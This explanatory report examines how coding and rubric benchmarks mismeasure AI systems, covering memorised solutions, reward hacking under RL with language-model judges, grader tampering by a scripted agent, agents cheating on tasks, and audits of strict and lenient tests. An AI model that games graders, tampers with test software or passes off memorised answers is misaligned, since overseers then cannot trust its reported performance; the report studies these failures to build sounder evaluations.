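A sealed environment does not stop a model from using solutions it learned in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes how the company became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

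OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the solutions and 15 turns to try different ways of getting a model to reveal what it had memorized. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment verbatim from the original code, and Gemini reproduced the task description and the exact change when given little more than the task's ID. This is strong evidence that the models had been trained on some of the material. But OpenAI published examples without saying how many tasks each model had memorised, so nobody can use the examples to correct a score.

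OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark. Scores kept rising, and *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports a best result of 97% by September 2026. The same probing found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix.

Recall makes the score a poor guide to how the model would do on unfamiliar code, but it is not necessarily misconduct by the agent. Gui counts it as honest work because the model already has the knowledge when the run begins.

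### When the grader becomes the training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Any weakness in the grader then becomes something the model can learn to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as a sum:

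judge's score = true quality + effect of the judge's biases + random noise

Training can raise the score by improving quality or by appealing to the grader's biases. *RubricArmor* (2026) defines reward hacking as the case where the part of the score due to bias grows while quality stays flat or falls. It cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues that found this pattern in reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. In that study, more training past a certain point lowered the score from a separate "gold" reward model.

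The same thing happens with rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to HealthBench's hardest questions. Both judges' scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen to about 28% by step 600, while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

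One judge may be stricter than the other, so the gap between their scores proves little. But a constant difference in strictness cannot make one score fall while the other rises. A change in Sonnet's errors as the answers changed could also explain this pattern.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

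| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Eventually, well over half of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited were false passes by the panel's standard. The judge typically erred by accepting half of a two-part requirement or crediting a claim that the answer only implied.

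The strong judge made fewer errors, but the model could still exploit gaps in the rubric. On medical questions, a panel of judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out.

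The rule for combining criteria can make this worse. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria, and an answer meets three easy ones but misses the one about seeking urgent care. Adding the points gives the answer 75%. If the urgent-care criterion and two of the easy ones count only when the answer meets all of those three, it gets 25%.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this with a smaller Qwen model. Training on summed rubric points raised the model's HealthBench rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Grouping the original criteria, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the loss. The paper's full method also rewrites each group and adds conditions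 that cancel the group's credit. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the model's 54.1 before training.

These experiments used fairly small models, and language models did the held-out grading. Mahmoud's panel had agreed with human graders about as well as people agree with one another, but no clinicians graded the trained models' answers. It is therefore more certain that there was a loss than how large it was.

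### Defences

Some control submissions should attack the grading software itself. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, an empty patch fails every task, as it should. But under the original setup, a scripted agent could get full marks by tampering with the software that ran the tests, without changing the source code. An empty patch would not have revealed that weakness. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), another coding benchmark, therefore attacked its own graders during development. Its graders rebuild the program from source, prevent the agent's code from reading the expected outputs, and give no credit if fewer tests run than expected.

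Reading transcripts can reveal how an agent got its answer, which a pass rate cannot. Poolside uses judge models to flag known kinds of cheating, but the models can miss new kinds, so people and AI agents also continue to review samples. Some cases are hard to classify. In one task, an agent found a similar program on its author's website and used it as inspiration, which a good engineer might also do. Adams and colleagues recommend stating in the task what counts as cheating. In early tests, this reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Stating the rule also made it fairer to penalise agents that ignored it.

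During training, a separate grader can show when to stop. It should use different criteria as well as a different judge, because a better judge with the same rubric will still miss what the rubric leaves out. Yang and colleagues used their second judge only at intervals because it cost 20 times as much as the training judge. They also tried randomly dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model could not rely on any one criterion. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this raised scores late in training by up to 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science. The best medical score barely changed (31.5% against 31.2%), so a builder who stopped ordinary training at its peak would have done about as well.

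A second grader stays independent only if nobody optimises against it. A builder who tries hundreds of training runs and keeps the one that the second grader scores highest is also selecting for that grader's errors, and needs fresh human labels to check the chosen run.

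## What outside audits of public graders have found

Outsiders can check the verdicts of a public grader, and they have done so most often for coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, its intended successor SWE-Bench Pro, and Datacurve's rival benchmark, DeepSWE. Published error figures for these three range from 0.3% to 66%. The graders differ in quality, but much of that range comes from reviewers counting different things.

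### How an audit works

An audit has four steps:

1. Draw a sample, either of tasks or of outputs that the grader has already marked.
2. Regrade each item without relying on the grader's verdict.
3. Investigate each disagreement to decide which side was wrong, and classify the grader's faults.
4. Divide the number of faults by the number of items checked.

The percentage an audit reports means different things depending on whether the auditor samples tasks or outputs. If a task's tests require an exact error message that the instructions never mention, an auditor who samples tasks counts a fault, even if every model happens to write that message. In that case, sampling outputs would reveal no error, because the grader rejected no correct output. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, found four similar tasks, where the tests required one choice among several reasonable ones,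 yet at least 90% of the leading agents passed.

An auditor can prove that a test is too lenient by finding a wrong solution that passes. Proving that a test is too strict is harder, because the auditor has to show that a rejected solution meets a task description written in ordinary language. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a demanding way to do this for SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training agents. The auditing models had to write an alternative fix and run it to confirm that the tests rejected it. They reported overly strict tests in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%). A language model still judged whether each alternative was reasonable, and on 128 of the tasks only one of the two model families upheld the verdict.

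### Strict tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified came from a review of SWE-bench tasks. According to *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), 93 developers screened 1,699 of them and flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of those screened and drew the benchmark's 500 tasks from the rest. Epoch AI has described the error rate of SWE-bench Verified as relatively low.

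In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many faults had survived the screening. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The task counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages:

| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
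| Tests demand details of one implementation | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests check features missing from the description | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| **Total** | **82** | **59.4%** | **16.4%** |

OpenAI found faults in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which is 59.4% of the 138 it audited. It chose tasks where strict tests were most likely. The other 362 tasks probably contain fewer strict tests, because o3 solved them reliably. They could still contain many lenient tests, which don't make a model fail and so would not have brought a task into the sample.

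One of the 49 tasks comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user asks that pylint's diagram generator read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name, although the task description doesn't mention it. An agent that makes the generator read type hints correctly without a function of that name fails, because the test file stops with an import error before it checks any diagram.

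A task from SymPy, the algebra library, has the second fault. The developers' change fixed three separate problems with one function, and the tests cover all three. The task description covers only one, so an agent that follows it exactly fails.

OpenAI called the faulty tasks extremely difficult or impossible, but models pass many of them. *SLR-Eval* reports a 97% score for September 2026. A system with that score fails about 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Some of those passes may come from lucky guesses and others from memorised solutions.

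Aggarwal and Hu searched the whole benchmark for overly strict tests. They gave each task's description and tests to two judge models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and flagged a task only if both judged that the tests would reject some reasonable correct fix. On tasks with known labels, the models caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The labeled tasks were clear cases on which human reviewers had agreed, so the models may do worse on borderline ones.

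The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%). In one, the issue is that a date selector crashes when someone enters an enormous year, but the tests require the selector to return exactly "0-0-0". The 30 best public submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

To check whether the flagged tasks had a low success rate just because they were hard, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests' strict requirements, then regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed those tasks, and 61% passed. Some of these passes may be undeserved, since loosening a test can let in wrong solutions. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on unflagged tasks, 29% of the failed solutions passed. If every new pass on the flagged tasks were deserved, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 percentage points.

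A much smaller check found little sign that the tests were too strict. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR had maintainers of three of the 12 projects review agents' solutions. Among 27 issues where the tests had rejected a solution, the maintainers judged a rejected solution valid for only one. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such issues runs from about 0.1% to 19%. METR counted a rejection as wrong only if a maintainer would have merged the code, so it would not count working but badly written solutions that Aggarwal and Hu would consider wrongly rejected.

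### Lenient tests in SWE-bench Verified

*RoboBugBench* (2026) notes that the original screening measured only whether tests rejected valid solutions. Other researchers later looked for wrong solutions that passed. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises an early study of three systems, which found that on average 7.8% of passing solutions were incorrect.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report more than twice that rate in a larger study, *SWE-ABS*. They added tests for code that the existing tests did not reach, and tests to reject plausible but wrong solutions they had generated. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had passed before (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

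New tests can also be too strict. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu's team found 53 tasks whose added tests depended on behaviour specific to the reference solution. The team revised or removed those tests before the main count, but any it missed would inflate the 19.8%.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), a language model wrote extra tests for 11 weak tasks. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 failed on the reference solution. A judge model that only read the tests had rated 10 of the 11 tasks as repaired, but only three counted as repaired after Rajan discarded the tests that failed on the reference solution. Letting the language model try again raised the number to nine.

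Rajan also had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong solutions for 49 tasks, and for 14 of them (29%) at least one passed the tests. The model succeeded on nine tasks in the first round and five more in two later rounds, in which it could learn from its failures. *RoboBugBench* cites another study in which 77% of the benchmark's tasks accepted at least one incorrect solution. Such figures depend on how hard the auditor tries, and they show how easily someone could fool a grader, not how often ordinary agents do.

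To find out whether real submissions benefit from the weak tasks, Rajan compared the scores of 134 submissions on those 14 tasks with their scores on the other 35. After adjusting for rated difficulty, the submissions scored 14 points higher on the weak tasks, with a reported interval of 12 to 16 points. That interval looks too narrow because all 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks, and adding more submissions wouldn't show whether the 14 weak tasks were easier in ways the ratings missed. All 14 also came from only two of the 12 projects.

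METR's main finding sounds worse than any of these, but it measures whether maintainers would merge the code, which depends on more than passing tests. Four maintainers reviewed 265 agent-written solutions that had passed the tests, without being told who wrote them. They would have merged roughly half as many as the test results suggest. METR had already adjusted this figure for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers rejected some solutions because the code did not work or broke something else, and others for style or for not following project standards, which the tests were never meant to check. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would.

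Tests that are too strict lower a score, and tests that are too lenient raise it. Aggarwal and Hu's changes would raise the scores of leading submissions by up to 12 points, while Yu's lowered the top agent's score by 16.6. Correcting only one kind of fault could therefore make a score less accurate.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 of them.

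Two separate reviews then examined those 286 tasks. In one, AI agents ran the tests and explored each project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both totals leave out any broken tasks the filter missed.

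Many of the faults resemble those in SWE-bench Verified. In one task described by The Decoder, the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. OpenAI also found tasks whose tests an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

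Other groups have reviewed all 731 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu used the same two judges as before. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which needed reliable tasks for a benchmark of its own, had a language model score the quality of each task's tests and kept those above a threshold. Dan and colleagues, who maintain SWE-Bench Pro, reviewed every task for version 2. Theirs is not an outside audit, but it is the most thorough:

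| Reviewer | What counted | Tasks | Share of 731 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Task is broken | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | Task is broken | 249 | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests are too strict | 258 | 35% |
| *SWEPatchTest* | Low score for test quality | 270 | 37% |
| Dan and colleagues | Task repaired or removed | 480 | 66% |

The reviewers may have picked different tasks, even though the first four totals are close. Aggarwal and Hu counted only strict tests, while OpenAI's totals also include lenient ones.

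The maintainers' 66% is higher mainly because it includes every task that received its own change. On 223 of those tasks, they changed only the files that run the grading, for example to run just the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests. Excluding these leaves 257 tasks, or 35%. The most common fault among the 257, affecting 141 tasks, was tests that required something the instructions never stated.

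An independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks found a different pattern, with lenient tests as the most common fault. Its author published it just after OpenAI's February recommendation, as a warning against switching to the benchmark. One task asks for a way to register on a forum without an email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Another task had the opposite fault. The original developers had made "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and the tests were written before they noticed, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

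The method came from the same author's audit of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2. In that audit, which Gabor describes in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Claude Opus 4.5 read each task's instructions, tests and reference solution and rated the test coverage from 1 to 5. Gabor then checked the 15 tasks rated 3 or below, judged two to be false alarms and lacked the expertise to assess three more. Asking a model about test coverage naturally turns up lenient tests. The SWE-Bench Pro audit also looked for overly strict tests, but starting from this method may partly explain why leniency came first.

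A coding system can sometimes pass a faulty task. Kim, who audited DeepSWE, also audited the whole public set of SWE-Bench Pro and reported, under the name kimjune01, that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly strict tests. That would be at least 110 tasks. But according to kimjune01's *swebench-pro*, a coding system Kim built passed 694 of 728 tasks and failed only 34. Kim had left out the other three tasks because their own reference solutions failed the official grader.

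At least 70 of the supposedly unsolvable tasks must therefore have been passable. They may still have been unfair, since Kim acknowledges that the models could have seen these projects in training, so a high score cannot show that the tests are sound.

### Datacurve's comparison with DeepSWE

Datacurve audited graders' verdicts rather than the tasks. In May 2026, it drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from DeepSWE. Ten model configurations attempted each task three times, for a total of 900 runs per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each solution worked.

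| | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Correct solutions rejected | 24% | 1.1% |

These figures come from VentureBeat. Datacurve's website gives slightly different ones for SWE-Bench Pro, 8% and 25%.

VentureBeat's figures of 8.5% and 24% for SWE-Bench Pro are probably shares of all runs, although its wording suggests a false pass rate and a false fail rate. It also reports that about a third of the verdicts were wrong, which fits shares of all runs because the two figures add up to 32.5%. If they were a false pass rate and a false fail rate, the overall error rate would have to lie between 8.5% and 24%.

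The difference matters to anyone who wants to correct a score. If the grader passed half of all runs, then in every 100 runs it would accept 41.5 good solutions and reject 24, a false fail rate of 37%. It would also accept 8.5 bad solutions and reject 26, a false pass rate of 25%. Putting 24% and 8.5%, which are shares of all runs, into the correction formula would give the wrong answer.

The effective sample is also smaller than 900 runs. A strict test tends to reject correct solutions from every model, so 30 runs of one task provide much less information than runs of 30 different tasks. In the worst case, where all runs of a task share the same fault, the 24% has a margin of error of about 15 points. For DeepSWE, 0.3% and 1.1% are only about three and ten runs.

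Datacurve had an interest in the result because it was launching DeepSWE as the better benchmark. It published the tasks, the agents' runs and the grading software, so others can repeat the comparison. But the verdicts depend on its judge model, and when a judge model's verdict and the test results differ, the judge model is often wrong.

In *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, Faros AI, which sells evaluation software, examined 152 SWE-Bench Pro solutions that failed the tests but got high marks from its own judge. Only 23% were valid solutions with a different design. Almost half were near misses with a real defect, such as a broken import. Faros's judge scores solutions on a scale, so it was bound to give some failures high marks. Datacurve's judge may have been more accurate.

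Independent evidence supports Datacurve's ranking of the two benchmarks. *SWEPatchTest* applied the same quality check to both and kept 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (97%) but only 461 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 (63%).

DeepSWE's grader may still make more than a few errors. In Kim's audit, four of its 113 reference solutions failed their own tests, for reasons Kim could not establish. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), which followed in June, reports that the company removed some unreliable tests and fixed software dependencies that had changed since the first release. Most models' scores moved by a few points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%.

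Zhang and colleagues looked for lenient tests in DeepSWE. They removed one block of changes from each reference solution and ran the tests on what was left. On 36 of 106 tasks (34%), the incomplete solution still got full marks.

This seems to conflict with Datacurve's figure of 0.3%, but the two measure different things. Zhang's team made the omissions on purpose, and agents may rarely leave out those same parts. Some of the omitted blocks may also have had little effect on the program's behavior. However, VentureBeat reports that Claude models on DeepSWE often implemented only one of two parallel features. The tests caught the cases that Datacurve counted as failures, but the results on the 36 tasks suggest that they could miss others.

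### Why the audits disagree

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified began with tasks that a model often failed, so it was more likely to find tests that were too strict. Yu's team began with solutions that had passed, so it could find only tests that were too lenient. A random sample avoids both biases, but a sample of 30 or 100 tasks gives only a rough estimate.

An audit with a strict definition of a fault can count a test that no real solution has ever failed, while one with a looser definition can excuse a test that many solutions have failed. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro required the instructions to state every behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how to implement it. OpenAI was more lenient and also accepted unstated requirements that an agent could reasonably infer from the surrounding code.

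Human reviewers and models often disagree about the same task. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers' judgements matched the agent pipeline's categories in 74% of cases. Dan and colleagues had engineers check the 200 tasks that two AI-assisted audits had flagged, and the engineers rejected the flags on 45 of them. More than half of the rejected flags claimed that the instructions gave away the solution.

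Requiring two judges to agree can remove many false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18% of Aggarwal and Hu's sound tasks, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude together wrongly flagged 4%. But Claude alone did as well as the pair, so a builder might get the same benefit by choosing a better judge.

Engineers can also test a task by solving it. After rewriting unclear instructions, Dan and colleagues gave each new version to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept the rewrite only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that the instructions gave at least one person enough information to succeed, but not that every correct solution would pass. The approach is also labor-intensive. The whole review took 23 engineers 404 hours.

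### Which audits needed public tests

Most of these audits required the hidden tests, which are public but not shown to the agent. Aggarwal and Hu compared the tests with the descriptions, and Yu and colleagues added more tests. Kim needed the tests, the reference solutions and the software environment, but no model.

METR's maintainers reviewed the agents' code without seeing the tests. METR took that code, and the record of which solutions had passed, from Epoch AI's published runs. Aggarwal and Hu saved a great deal of work by using stored solutions, regrading 2,186 of them without running any agents. A judge model like Datacurve's can also assess a solution without seeing the tests, but someone still has to run the official grader to get verdicts for comparison.

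The SWE-Bench Pro figures here cover only its 731 public tasks. The benchmark also has a held-out set and a commercial set, both private, so outsiders cannot check whether those tasks have the same faults.

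## What must be public for a score to be checked

Outsiders could audit SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro because the builders released the tests. How thoroughly anyone can check a score depends on which parts of the grader and which records its owner publishes.

### Recomputing, regrading and rerunning

Suppose a company reports that its model passed 72 of 100 tasks. An outsider can recompute the score from the stored verdicts, which would expose a counting mistake, or regrade the stored outputs, which would expose verdicts that differ from the published grader's. Rerunning the whole evaluation, with new attempts at every task, could show that the company had reported an unusually lucky run.

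| Part | Recomputing | Regrading | Rerunning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored verdicts | Needed | For comparison | For comparison |
| Rule for combining verdicts | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Stored outputs, including files an agent left | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Grading code and its software environment | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Tests, reference answers or rubric | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
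| Judge model, prompt and settings, if any | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Task instructions and materials | Not needed | Often needed | Needed |
| The tested system and the software that runs it | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

*RAMP* (2026), a study of how the method of reading a model's answer affects its score, shows how saved data allow results to be checked. The researchers had kept the raw scores that each model gave to its possible first tokens. They used these to derive 16,140 answers again, and all matched the processed results. They also recalculated 217 accuracy figures from a table of individual results, and all matched. These checks rule out processing errors, but they cannot show whether the answer key was right.

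An agent's final message is not enough to regrade its work. For *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which tests agents in simulated environments, the researchers saved a snapshot of each environment's final state and a log of events, so a second grader could check the results without rerunning the agents. The second grader was only partly independent, because the AI coding assistant that wrote it had helped build the original graders and had already seen how many runs passed in each family of tasks.

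Regrading with a different grader is more informative, because the same grader tends to repeat its mistakes. Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *PLE*, describe a Google benchmark of 85 engineering tasks, such as routing pipes and cables through an equipment hall. Claude Opus 5.5 judges the rubric items. When the researchers had Claude regrade 1,159 stored runs, it repeated 98.7% of its verdicts. Gemini 4 Argon agreed with Claude's second set of verdicts on 95.5% of items and gave scores 1.3 points higher on average.

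The team also used the stored runs to measure self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own model's work. On the 44 tasks graded entirely by rubric, replacing the Claude judge with the Gemini judge raised Gemini's score by 3.6 points and Claude's by 1.3. The 2.3-point difference combines the self-preference of both judges. Anyone with the same outputs and rubrics could repeat the comparison without paying for new attempts.

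A rerun costs much more. In its best configuration on PLE, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 63 minutes and $17.18 per attempt. Three attempts at all 85 tasks would cost about $4,400 and take about 268 hours of agent time, although many attempts can run in parallel.

A rerun also produces new outputs, so the outsider has to decide how large a difference in score is suspicious. When Opus 5.5 ran the same PLE task three times, its best and worst scores differed by 15.4 points on average. Its average over the whole benchmark varied much less, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.3 to 1.8 points. A 15-point change on one task is therefore normal, but a 10-point change in the overall score would need an explanation.

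Recalculating scores from stored data allows a stricter standard. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (2026) requires its decision files to match byte for byte when the scoring is rerun on the stored answers. New requests to the models would give different answers, so the paper reports intervals for its results.

Some differences in scores come from the hardware and settings. *RAMP* compared two ways of reading a small model's answers on two setups that differed in processor, numerical precision and image preprocessing. One method scored 14.4 points below the other on the first setup and 20.2 points below it on the second. Without a record of the setups, an outsider could mistake this 5.8-point discrepancy for an error in the original work.

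A project may publish enough for some checks but not others. *Logical AI OS* (2026) tests a "governance layer", software outside a language model that is meant to make the model follow instructions better. The author published the prompts, answers, verdicts and checking program, but not the layer. Outsiders can regrade the published answers and rebuild the tables, but can't generate new answers or try the layer on new data. The author calls the results "recomputable" but "not independently re-runnable".

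### The case for publishing

The most direct benefit of publication is that more people can find faults. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* argues for releasing tasks early because new agents keep finding valid solutions and loopholes that the builders did not anticipate. A typical task in Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code, so nobody can judge at a glance whether it is sound.

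Publication also makes old scores easier to correct. Terminal-Bench gives each task a version number that shows whether, after a change, the maintainers can keep the old results or must regrade the saved work or rerun the agents. They can regrade only if the grader runs in a separate container from the agent.

If an update to a 100-task benchmark fixes the tests for six tasks and the agent's environment for four others, maintainers who stored the agent's outputs can regrade the six and rerun only the four. Without the outputs, they have to rerun all ten. If the outputs are public, outsiders can apply a proposed fix and see which scores change, as Aggarwal and Hu did with SWE-bench Verified.

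Readers also need information about the grader to tell whether two scores are comparable. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In 22 of them, the developers copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. They reran the models they compared against under one setup in only eight reports. Copying is sometimes the only option, but readers then need to know which scores were copied and how they were produced.

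*Benchmark Factory* (2026), which describes a system that creates coding benchmarks, shows that replacing the judge with one from another model family raised agents' scores by about 11.5 points but left their ranking unchanged. If one report gives a system 72% and another gives its rival 80%, a difference in graders could account for the whole 8-point gap.

An open-weight judge also permits methods that a hosted judge may not. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) uses a scoring formula that needs the judge's probability for each of the ten digits, but hosted models return only some of these. The training data of hosted models are also closed, so the researchers could not have checked whether a hosted judge had already seen the test material.

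Finally, published components save work for other builders. Ghosh and co-authors argue that reusing tasks, environments and tools leaves people more time for the work that needs expert knowledge, including validation.

### The case for withholding

The main objection to publishing tests and solutions is that they can end up in training data, as they did with SWE-bench Verified, and nobody can make them secret again.

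A developer with unlimited access to a grader can also tune a system to it, even without training on the answers. Suppose a developer grades 20 equally good versions of a model, and chance varies their scores with a standard deviation of two points. The highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Hiding the grader's code doesn't prevent this, so the grader's owner also has to limit how many versions a developer can submit.

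Lushtaku and colleagues acknowledge that users of JudgeArena could also adjust the judge itself until it favours a particular method. They respond by supplying default settings and recording any departure from them, which helps only if the user publishes the record.

Other restrictions are legal or ethical. Stored conversations may contain personal information, and a builder may have no right to redistribute the documents in a task. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* releases lists of screenshots, with scripts to download them, instead of the full sets. This avoids redistributing the images, but the check fails if a website removes or replaces an image.

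Builders can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing material they are allowed to share. For PLE, engineers wrote some of the project files from scratch, and the team excluded any outside source whose licence it could not confirm. This is expensive. The engineers who created complete tasks earned an average of $4,663 per task.

Hazardous material is harder to replace. A rubric for a question about making a toxic chemical may have to list the correct steps, so publishing the rubric would publish the instructions.

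Contamination is a reason to hide tasks and reference answers, and privacy is a reason to hide some outputs. Neither usually justifies hiding the rule for combining verdicts or the number of unreadable replies.

### Partial openness

A common compromise is to publish the code and keep the tasks private. Outsiders can then check how the grader extracts answers, handles errors and calculates a score, but not whether a hidden test requires something missing from the instructions or whether a reference answer is wrong. Auditors found many such faults in SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks.

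The owner can also publish a sample of the tasks. Google is releasing 29 of PLE's 85 tasks, with their graders and the software that runs the agents, and keeping the other 56 private for a competition and leaderboard. A sample shows outsiders what the tasks and graders look like, but it gives limited assurance about the rest. Even if the 29 were chosen at random and reviewers found no faults in them, the reviewers could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most six of the 56 private tasks were faulty.

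A private set can be useful even when most of a benchmark is public. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduces Humanity's Last Exam, which has public questions and a private set for detecting overfitting. If a model scores 60% on the public questions and 45% on equally hard private ones, it has probably memorised some answers or learned patterns specific to the public set. Outsiders still have to trust the owner's word that the two sets are equally hard and that the private answers are correct.

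Another option is to release everything once the benchmark is no longer in use. In the meantime, the owner can publish a hash of the hidden files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits them. When the files come out, outsiders can confirm that they match the hash. But by then people may have chosen products or set policy using a faulty score, and if a company has withdrawn the judge model, no one can regrade with the original grader.

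A trusted auditor can inspect material that the public is not allowed to see. This is probably the best option for hazardous tasks, but readers then depend on the auditor's skill and independence. The audit report should therefore state how many tasks the auditor checked, how the auditor chose them, what counted as a fault and who paid for the audit. Even with those details, a reader cannot settle a dispute about a particular test.

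### How real projects divide the parts

The Hugging Face guide to agent evaluations treats openness as a separate decision for each part of an evaluation. According to *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드*, the guide has a table of what to publish and what to protect, covering tasks, environments, graders, traces and results, and a six-item checklist to complete before release. A builder who follows it can keep a test set hidden and still publish the scoring code.

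#### JudgeArena's metadata files

JudgeArena saves a metadata file with every run. It records:

- the exact command and all settings, including defaults
- the version of JudgeArena's code and of the software it depends on
- hashes of the judge's prompts and of the set of questions
- the start and end times, the totals, and the names and sizes of the other output files

Individual verdicts go in a separate table. The prompt hashes show whether two runs used the same wording, and an outsider can use the code version to find that wording. The hash of the question set shows whether both runs covered the same questions.

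Lushtaku and colleagues print a shortened file from a run of 30 comparisons. It lists 3 wins, 23 losses, 2 ties, 2 missing results and a win rate of 0.143. A reader can work out the scoring rule from these numbers. Counting each tie as half a win and dropping the missing results gives 4 ÷ 28, or 0.143. Counting the missing results as losses would give 4 ÷ 30, or 0.133.

According to the paper's appendix, the recorded information is enough to reconstruct any evaluation fully, but the limitations section lists two exceptions: variation in graphics chips and changes to hosted closed models. The sample file also identifies the judge by name, without a hash of its weights, so it would not show if someone replaced the weights under the same name.

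#### A private benchmark on public infrastructure

In *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, Rogge (2026) reports running six open models on PLE entirely on Hugging Face's infrastructure, and published the code. This makes a run easier to repeat for someone who has access to the tasks, but it doesn't make private tasks public. Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks, similarly has a public registry where only members of the publishing organisation can see a private dataset.

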